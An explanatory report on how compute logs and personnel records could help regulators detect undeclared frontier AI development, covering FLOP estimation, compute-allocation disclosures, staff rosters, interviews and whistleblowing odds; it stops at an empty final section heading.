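# Mandatory records of personnel and compute use in the oversight of AI development

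## What are these records, and what could a regulator learn from them?

Proposals to regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on two kinds of record. A compute log lists the jobs that ran on a set of computers, including which chips each job used, how long it ran and who it was for. ("Compute" means computing work, or the capacity of machines to do it.) A personnel record lists the people who work on an AI model, their roles and what they can access. A law could require AI developers to keep both, and could put a similar duty on companies that rent out computers, run data centers or sell chips.

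Interest in such records comes partly from a gap in licensing. Suppose a government allows the development of powerful AI only at sites it has authorized. The regulator learns a good deal from the licensing process, but only about sites whose owners applied. If a developer fails to report work at another site that the law requires it to report, that work is undeclared development. The regulator needs some other way to detect it, and records of staff and computing use are one candidate.

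### Training runs, chips and clusters

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by repeatedly passing data through the model and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. This process is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The trained model can then answer requests, and each answer takes far less compute than the training run.

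An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these steps at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can do at most 990 trillion steps a second, and the paper assumes that a real run gets 30% of that. A run of GPT-4's size would then take roughly 19 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour. That is more than two thousand years on a single H100, or about 39 days on 20,000 of them.

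The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging intermediate results, so developers network them into a cluster, usually inside one data center because distance slows the exchange. Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, makes a single location less necessary. Developers pay for these clusters because more compute has reliably produced better models. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by using more chips.

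Many AI developers rent computing clusters from cloud companies, also called compute providers. The developer sends a program to the cluster over the network, and the provider typically bills by the chip-hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this arrangement to the large upfront cost of building such a facility. It also notes that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with one provider, so the developer and provider can be the same company or closely tied. When they are separate, the provider holds a record that the developer did not write.

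### Keeping, reporting, verifying, permitting

"Mandatory records" can mean four duties, which people often confuse. Under a duty to keep records, the developer of a training run writes down what ran and stores it, and the regulator may never look at it. Under a duty to report, the developer sends the record or a summary of it to the regulator, typically once the run passes a set compute threshold. Verification means somebody checks the report against evidence the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's invoices. If permission is required, the developer may not start the run until the regulator agrees.

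Heim and colleagues criticized both the European Union's AI Act and US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, for requiring reports without a practical way to spot-check them or gather evidence. They also warned that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report. The order required developers to notify the government before the largest runs, but not to wait for an answer. Thresholds usually have a similarly limited role. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

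Where the law only requires reports, a developer may train a model in any building as long as it reports the run. Developing a model "outside licensed facilities" can be a violation only where the law also requires permission.

No country appears to license AI development sites today, but a U.S. bill proposes something close. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their own legislation, Sanders and Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal body has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) describes a permit to work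 on advanced AI at all, and full agency access to developers' data centers. A training site would need no license after the pause in the newspaper's account but would come under the permit system in Wilkins's, though the permit seems to attach to the company rather than the building.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill with sponsors from both parties, would rely on reporting and verification rather than require developers to get permission before starting work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the government would instead license independent organizations to assess developers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside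 review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Neither bill is law. In mid-November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* said the new Democratic majorities were likely to press for rules on frontier models, but that the scope and timing of any law were uncertain under divided government. An existing federal scheme, based on a June 2026 executive order, lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

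### Is there anything to see?

Record-keeping requirements depend on AI development leaving traces a regulator could record. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) gives four reasons to doubt that it does. Development can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It can be diffuse, because people working on one component may be far apart. It can be discrete, meaning that separate components are made in different places and years by people who never coordinated. It can also be opaque, because makers can keep the inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them.

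Scherer compared AI development with twentieth-century hazards such as nuclear technology and toxic chemicals. Those required expensive plants with staff on site, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was doing what and where. His contrasting example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that anyone can propose changes to. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 modifications. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen modifications, and their profiles listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, or no location. He added that firms could move such work abroad if domestic rules became too intrusive.

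He also qualified the argument by writing that large, visible companies might dominate the field after all, particularly if computing power turned out to be crucial. It has been crucial for the most capable general models, and Sastry and colleagues build their case for regulating compute on that fact. They list four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable, they argue, because a large cluster needs a great deal of power, cooling and floor space. They estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off its user, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. It also comes from few suppliers. In 2024, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPU design, and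 Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depended on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, built.

Most of the objections come from the same paper. Owners could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although no AI supercomputer was known to be hidden that way when the paper was written. A regulator that finds a data center still doesn't know which models its chips are training, and most data centers also do work unrelated to AI. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so models trained below a fixed threshold can be more capable each year. Progress in distributed training would make the sites smaller and harder to identify. Some specialized models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used at most about a hundredth of the compute that GPT-4 did.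 Buyers cut off from chips have already smuggled them or rented them abroad.

The two works disagree less than it first seems. Scherer was mostly describing people writing code, which is as easy to do unobserved now as it was in 2016, while Sastry and colleagues describe running that code at great scale. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but rate talent, meaning the people, "medium" for detectability and "low" for quantifiability. An inspector can therefore check a compute log against physical hardware, but has much less physical evidence for checking a personnel record. They also rate the finished model "low" for detectability, because its owner can copy it and run the copies on modest hardware, so a regulator that misses the training run may have trouble finding the model.

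### Three cases

What a regulator can learn from a record depends on who holds it. A developer's filing omits undeclared development by definition, so the regulator can detect such development only when the filing, or the lack of one, conflicts with another record or with something somebody observed. The examples that follow are invented, with figures to make the comparison concrete.

**The developer records the work itself.** Suppose a licensed developer with 10,000 chips files a log for June. The chips could supply 7.2 million chip-hours over the thirty days, and the logged jobs add up to 4 million. That gap alone is not suspicious, because chips stand idle or break down. But if the site's electricity meter shows that the cluster ran close to full load all month, the regulator has about 3 million unlogged chip-hours to ask about. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the chips serving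 users, which the law did not require the developer to log. Without the meter, though, the regulator would have had no reason to ask. Personnel records also need something to be compared with, since a list of sixty engineers assigned to a model looks odd only beside a filing that declares no training run.

**Only a third party has a record.** Suppose a developer without a license rents its chips and files nothing. The cloud company's invoices show 5 million chip-hours sold to one customer over two months, which the company regards as an ordinary sale. The work comes to light when someone compares the invoices with the regulator's list of declared runs and finds no entry for that customer. For this to work, the regulator must be able to get the invoices and trace the name on them to the real customer. Know-your-customer checks, which require a provider to establish who the customer is, who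 owns it and what it will use the service for, are meant to make that tracing possible. If the developer divides the work between two providers, each sees only its own part, and the regulator has to add the parts together. A chip seller's records can be used in the same way. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which producers and resellers would report transfers of AI chips. A delivery of 8,000 chips to a company that has declared no cluster would be the same kind of mismatch.

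**Nobody has a record.** If a group trains a model in its own building, on chips it bought before any registry existed, and keeps no log, the regulator has no records to compare and depends on observation. That may be enough to find a large cluster, because tens of megawatts of demand are hard to hide from a power company and satellite images show most large data centers. The regulator could then see that a running site is missing from the register. An employee might also come forward, or a capable model might appear online with no declared run behind it. A small cluster has few visible physical signs. An eight-chip H100 machine draws about 10 kilowatts, and people outside an office would have no reason to suspect that it held a few of them.

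## How is the computing power used in AI development counted and logged?

Cloud companies bill in chip-hours, while laws on large training runs usually set their thresholds in FLOP. A regulator comparing a cloud company's invoice with a developer's declaration may therefore first have to convert one into the other. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no standard method for measuring the compute used to train a model.

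*Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes two ways to estimate the number of operations used in training. An analyst can count them from the model's design and the amount of data, or calculate them from the time the chips spent on training.

### Counting from the model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data, the chips run the model forward to get a prediction, then work backward through it to find how each parameter should change. On the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts such a pair as two FLOP, which matches the way chip makers usually state speeds. The backward pass often takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to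 Sevilla and colleagues, so it adds four more. That gives the usual formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful historical example because the company published enough to try both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek (2024) reports, but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through a few of them. Parameters that sit out a token do no arithmetic, so the formula takes the 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the count is:

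6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much, and would place the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ instead of well below it. A developer's filing therefore has to state the number of active parameters. The formula is also approximate. For example, it omits the computation needed to relate each token to the others in a passage, which grows as passages get longer.

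### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Utilization, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves, is the hard part of the calculation. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for other chips, so no run reaches the speed on the specification sheet. In an example they call simplified, Heim and Koessler use an A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, which would do 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% utilization for large language models when no better estimate is available, which would reduce the week's work to about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

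DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main run over the 14.8 trillion tokens. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The published figures are consistent. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion. Its 2,048 chips would have needed 54 days to run that many hours, which fits the "less than two months" in the report.

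At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those chip-hours. The count from the model was 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the two methods agree if the chips averaged about 35% of that peak. Because the 35% comes from dividing one number by the other, it doesn't independently confirm either. But it is a plausible utilization, and a tenfold error in the tokens or the chip-hours would have produced an implausible one.

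The calculation also depends on the number format the chips use. Eight-bit numbers are less precise than 16-bit ones, but an H800 can process them about twice as fast. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. The same run achieved only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. An inspector who knew the chip-hours and assumed 30% utilization would get 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 5.7 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit peak. A compute log meant for conversion into FLOP should therefore record the number format as well as the chip.

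Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from a model's parameters and training tokens when it has those details, because estimates from hardware usually rest on assumptions. A regulator may have to use hardware records instead, since parameters and tokens are known mainly to the developer, while a cloud company can supply chip-hours without having access to the model.

### Comparing the two counts

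If a developer reports a model's parameters and training tokens as well as the chip-hours used, an inspector can check whether the chip utilization these figures imply is plausible. Suppose a developer declared a model with DeepSeek-V3's parameters and tokens but only 800,000 chip-hours. The chips would have had to run at 115% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or at 58% of their 8-bit peak, which is high enough to question. One explanation would be that the developer did part of the training on undeclared chips.

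A mismatch in the other direction would also be informative. With 8 million chip-hours for the same model, the implied utilization falls to 12%. The engineers might have been inefficient, several runs might have failed, or the same chips might also have trained a second model that is missing from the filing.

The test is too coarse to catch small omissions. If the inspector would accept any utilization from 30% to 40%, DeepSeek's 2.664 million chip-hours are compatible with anything from 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a difference of nearly a third of the run. A developer who understands the formula can also make up two figures that agree, so at least one of them should come from someone other than the developer. Power readings and live utilization data could narrow the range. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes an estimator that adds both to the hardware method,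 although its experiments ran on a single workstation.

### What belongs in the count

DeepSeek reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Besides pre-training, this includes 119,000 hours of training on longer texts and 5,000 hours of post-training, in which developers adjust a trained model's behavior. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested the model's design. The cost table also has no line for training the "teacher" model, one of the company's R1 series, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3.

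Whether those omissions matter depends on what the rule counts. A recital in the EU's AI Act, a passage that explains the law's purpose, describes a cumulative count that covers pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that research linking compute to ability concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that a running total would be impractical because many people may fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

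They also acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A regulator would hardly notice a gain of that size from a 1% increase in the count, so the choice between the two rules makes little difference for fine-tuning that uses little compute. It makes more difference for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024. The formula with the factor of six does not fit reinforcement learning well either, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts, which takes only the forward pass, about two FLOP per parameter per token. A developer may discard most of those attempts.

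Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* identifies other uses of compute that existing counts leave out. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Synthetic data can pass on ability in a similar way, and reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, need training of their own. All three create a loophole if the law counts only the final training run. For example, if a teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its student took 3 × 10²⁴, the student counted alone would fall below the EU threshold, even though much of its ability came from a model above that threshold.

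Adding the teacher's compute to the student's closes that loophole but causes double counting. If five students learn from the same teacher, each would have a count of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator who added them up would get 11.5 × 10²⁵ for a company that had used 3.5 × 10²⁵. Purchased and downloaded models raise the same problem. Epoch AI's database includes a pretrained base model's compute in the total for any model built on it, and records fine-tuning separately. A small team that downloads a model and spends 10²² FLOP adapting it could therefore have a total of more than 3 × 10²⁴. That total is the better guide to what the model can do, but a regulator looking for undeclared development needs both figures recorded separately, because only the smaller one corresponds to chips the team used and somebody could have noticed.

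Whether failed runs are counted depends partly on the method. Counting from the finished model leaves them out because tokens from an abandoned run never enter the formula, while counting chip-hours includes them unless someone subtracts them. A developer could lower its reported total by calling a run a failure and then reusing its output. A sensible rule would count an abandoned run whenever its parameters or data went into the final model. Experiments that contributed only knowledge could stay out of the model's total, but they belong in a log of the company's chip use.

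Safety testing is a harder case because counting tests for dangerous abilities toward a threshold would give a developer just below it a reason to test less. Exempting these tests removes that incentive but lets the developer avoid counting other work by labeling it as safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, whose guidance Heim and Koessler recommend, addresses the need for thresholds that companies can apply consistently. However, the Forum's members are large AI companies, which have a stake in what the count leaves out.

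### A log of everything the chips do

Counting compute one model at a time misses any work that a company doesn't attribute to a model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database accounting for all the compute it uses, in chip-hours. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on development needs such a system, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

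The proposal sorts jobs into four types, and the type determines what else the company must record. "Inference" means running a trained model to get an output.

| Field | Research and development | Inference for customers | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the job | Customer's access key or login | Internal access key | Owner of the job |
| Chip type, time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
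| Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Feeds into training? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it | None | Research jobs it launched | Jobs it monitors |

The **workload type** separates building models from running them, but the two overlap. Dean and Larsen class the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, even though they are part of training. A regulator who looked only at research jobs would therefore undercount the compute used in a training run that relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

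The **user** field links the chip-hours to someone the company can question. For research, it names the job's owner, and for inference, it gives the key or login used to send the request. A key can identify an account without revealing who controls it, so how well the field identifies outside customers depends on the provider's know-your-customer checks.

An inspector can use the chip type and time window to calculate the most work the job could have done. The inspector can also check whether two entries claim the same chips at the same time, or whether the entries for a given night add up to the load on the electricity meter. The proposal has no field for the building where the chips are. Inspectors don't need one to work out how a company divides its compute, but a regulator enforcing a rule about licensed facilities would have to add it.

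The **model** field is filled in for inference and monitoring jobs but left blank for research jobs, since the model that a research job will contribute to may not exist yet. To get a FLOP total for one finished model, a regulator would therefore have to trace the jobs behind it. The **data** field would help, because it identifies the code and datasets for each research job. For the other types of job, it gives the number of tokens. The company would also keep inference transcripts, except where it has promised a customer not to retain them, and would record whether each inference job, internal or for customers, feeds into training.

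The **links** are meant for tracing work done by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers now use them to write code and run experiments. If one engineer's request leads an agent to start forty experiments, a conventional log may show forty jobs with no person obviously behind them. Under the proposal, each research entry would list the jobs and agents it started and the agent that started it. An inspector could then follow the chain in either direction and ask about any missing link.

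In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of such a database, a user called "mchen" runs "train.py" on a dataset named "web-mix-v9" for 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A reader could recognize this as a sizable training job, but could not tell how many parameters the model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so the first counting method would require access to the code and data behind the entry.

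### Adding up different chips

Chip-hours from different types of chips cannot be added together directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but does not publish the share of each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Dean and Larsen would convert every entry into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. Outside analysts such as Epoch AI already use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers estimates, with margins of uncertainty, of the compute that five large developers rent or use.

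The obvious way to convert hours on one chip to hours on another is by peak speed. An A100 has 32% of the H100's 16-bit peak, so an hour on an A100 would count as 0.32 hours on an H100. But some jobs, including much of the work of answering requests, depend more on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, and by that measure an A100 hour would count as about 0.6 H100 hours. If a company used a million A100-hours for research and a million H100-hours for customers, research would make up 24% of its compute at the first rate and 38% at the second. The company could choose whichever rate suited it, which is a good reason for Dean and Larsen's requirement that it publish its conversion ratios.

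A fixed ratio still ignores how engineers arrange the chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia system in which one group of chips handles the memory-heavy part of each request and another handles the arithmetic-heavy part. The system does more useful work than a conventional cluster with the same peak speed.

### What the company would publish

After conversion and classification, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each use. Dean and Larsen suggest it could do this every two weeks. In their example, 64% goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. Programs that check for misuse take 4%, and other research takes another 4%. The last 2% is customer traffic that the company later trains on. Counting it as capabilities work raises the 64% to 66%.

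Anthropic's spending looks similar. Based on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. These are shares of spending, not chip-hours, and the larger share does not separate safety research from other work. The filing also does not explain how Anthropic divides its compute between training, research and serving. Outsiders can therefore use a public company's accounts to check roughly how much of its compute spending goes to serving customers, but not how much goes to the category that Dean and Larsen most want to limit.

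Along with the shares, the company would describe its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps thirty projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. This sampling is much better at exposing one large misclassified project than many small ones. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of that category's compute has a 96% chance of appearing in a sample of thirty, while one that uses a hundredth has a 26% chance.

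A small percentage can also hide a lot of compute. A company with 100,000 H100s could use up to 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If 7% of that is counted as idle, it comes to about 2.35 million chip-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Dean and Larsen's idle category includes chips held in reserve, equipment under repair and new machines that have not started work, all of which a normal data center has. But they would have the company estimate this category, so someone has to check that the chips were idle. To find a hidden training run, a regulator would need the entries behind the published summary.

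### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as any compute that helps make models more capable, even if the same work also improves safety. This includes training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, and the internal inference that supports them. AI systems and people would share the sorting of entries. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition and that there are many borderline cases.

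One entry in the mock-up log is hard to classify. A user called "rlopez" runs a program named "evals.py" on a dataset named "rl-envs-v2" for 12,400 chip-hours. The program's name suggests an evaluation, which might be a safety test. The dataset's name suggests environments for reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks to improve. Both could be accurate, since a developer can use the same tasks to measure a model and then to train it. The correct classification may depend on what the company does with the results months later.

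Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect rule. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, which they consider a much more serious error. They would also not worry about activities that use very little compute. That is reasonable for slowing a large company, where a few thousand chip-hours barely affect the total, but less so for a regulator concerned about small specialized models.

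They note that classing all of an AI company's work as capabilities work would be simpler and harder to manipulate. They prefer exemptions because these let a company spend its remaining compute on safety research and on giving outsiders access to its models. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if the exemptions prove too difficult to judge. Dean and Larsen warn that work can be misclassified without anyone explicitly lying, because staff under a limit have a reason to describe their projects in terms that keep them outside it. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

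## What would a record of who works on a model add?

The user field in a compute log can lead an inspector to whoever started a job, but it leaves out the people who designed the training run, prepared its data or approved its budget. A personnel record would include them too, and could give each person's name, employer, role, dates of joining and leaving the project, and access rights, such as permission to launch large jobs or to copy the finished model. It would have to include contractors, because a developer could otherwise keep people off the record by hiring them through an agency. It would also have to include staff abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty, anticipates a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips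 in a third.

Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens already register individual staff with the authorities, but no enacted AI law appears to require a roster of the people who work on a model. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes close to requiring one. The institute is a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans. Besides limiting training runs, the treaty would restrict research that advances toward such systems or makes violations harder to detect. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or who work in adjacent areas, monitor their employment status, and place auditors inside selected organizations. These provisions track individual researchers rather than listing everyone who works on a given project, as a roster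 would.

A regulator could use a roster to identify who is responsible for a model, choose whom to interview, notice when a team is too large or small for the declared work, and track specialists who leave for undeclared projects.

### Responsibility and interviews

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the treaty's drafters, catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. In one of them, five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way or planned. This method is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law under which chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers the signatures easy to obtain but useless against a highly competent adversary. A roster of personnel would improve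 the method a little, because the regulator, rather than the company, could choose who signs.

The same applies to interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from whistleblowing because an interviewee, unlike a whistleblower, may reveal a violation by accident. It proposes protecting trade secrets by limiting the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance. Interviews also need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high, with less than a year of preparation. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

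Suppose that 10 people in a department of 200 know about an undeclared training run. An inspector who picks 20 names at random has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the record also lists access rights, and only 30 people may launch jobs of that size, the inspector can interview those 30 and reach everyone who could have started the run. The people interviewed may still not talk, and a company that intends to deceive can leave the ten off the list. The regulator could compare the list with building-entry logs or payroll tax filings to find people the company left out.

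Interviewing people chosen from a roster works best against a licensed company that is hiding a second project, because a group unknown to the regulator will not have filed a roster.

### Counting teams and following specialists

Headcount is a weak guide to how much development a company is doing. Scher and colleagues collected the contributor lists that companies publish with their models: 1,135 people for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. The longest list is nearly six times as long as the shortest, and each company decides whom to credit. A regulator that treated 200 people as too few for a frontier model would have flagged DeepSeek.

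Comparing a company with its own past filings should be more informative. If a developer's declared projects employed 200 engineers in March and 120 in June, while its payroll stayed level, then 80 engineers have moved to something the company has not declared. They may be working on a product that the law doesn't cover, but it is still worth asking what they are doing, and the regulator would not have known to ask without the roster.

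Tracking specialists as they move between employers is more ambitious. It depends on the relevant skills being rare, and Scher and colleagues argue that they are. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, put the number of people he would trust with a very large compute budget at "sub-150". But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could plausibly keep track of a few thousand people, but not millions.

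Most departures will be innocent, but the reasons for them can be hard to establish. In January 2026 three prominent members of Thinking Machines, a company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, left for OpenAI. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed one of them, Barret Zoph, for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that the hiring had been under way for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The reasons remained unclear even though both companies were famous and both sides commented. If one in ten of the 5,000 changed jobs each year, a regulator would have 500 departures to review, and five people leaving for a secret project would be 1% of them. A cluster of departures from one team to no known employer would stand out more than a single resignation.

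Governments have tracked and paid specialists before. The International Science and Technology Center, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work. Offering researchers jobs may keep them out of secret projects more reliably than listing them in a database.

### How likely is somebody to report?

A secret gets harder to keep as more people share it. Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and that each of them, independently, reports it in a given year with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is:

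1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an assumed *p* of 1%, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of producing a report within the year, and a group of 200 has about an 87% chance. The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for AI companies. The best-known attempt to estimate it elsewhere is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which aims to show that large scientific hoaxes would soon be exposed. It uses three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, the paper takes the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumes that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and calculates *p* from these. The estimates are about 4 in a million per person per year for each of the first two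 cases and about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

| People who know | *p* = 1% (assumed) | *p* = 245 in a million | *p* = 4 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 200 | 87% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 71% | 2% |

There are good reasons to doubt the right-hand column's implication that whistleblowing is almost worthless as a check on AI companies. To get the lowest plausible *p* for PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as conspirators, although he acknowledged that far fewer would have known. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be about a hundred times higher.

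An opposite criticism is that *p* comes out too high if the sample contains only exposed secrets. Grimes conceded this bias but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* calls the study seriously flawed and finds no good evidence that conspiracies usually fail, since nobody can count the ones that succeeded. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, and several scientists in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked the equations. One error is that, when the conspirators gradually die off, Grimes's curve for the chance that the secret has come out by a given year rises and then falls, which is impossible because a secret cannot become unexposed. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, avoids this error by adding up the risk year by year.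 The simple formula above also avoids it because it covers one year and a fixed group.

The estimates of *p* are too uncertain for a regulator to rely on, but the effect of *n* holds despite the criticism. Cutting the group from 200 to 10 reduces the chance of a report about ninefold at the highest *p* in the table and twentyfold at the lowest. *n* counts only the people who know that the work is undeclared, so a company with thousands of employees can have a small *n* if it tells most of them that the paperwork is in order. Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence services could miss a project on an unconventional approach to AI, because it might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

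It is also doubtful that members of a small team would decide independently whether to report. Ten friends who believe in a project and own shares in it may all stay silent for the same reason, and in a larger group each person may wait for someone else to report. At a *p* of 1% a year, there is only a 28% chance that any of 200 people would report during a two-month training run, so most reports would come after the model had been trained.

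A personnel record can help people recognize a violation, though it does not make anyone more honest. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially view some of the claims their employer made to inspectors. An engineer who finds neither her name nor her training run in the filing knows that something is wrong. This would increase *n*, because people who had assumed the work was declared would learn that it was not.

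### Protecting people who report

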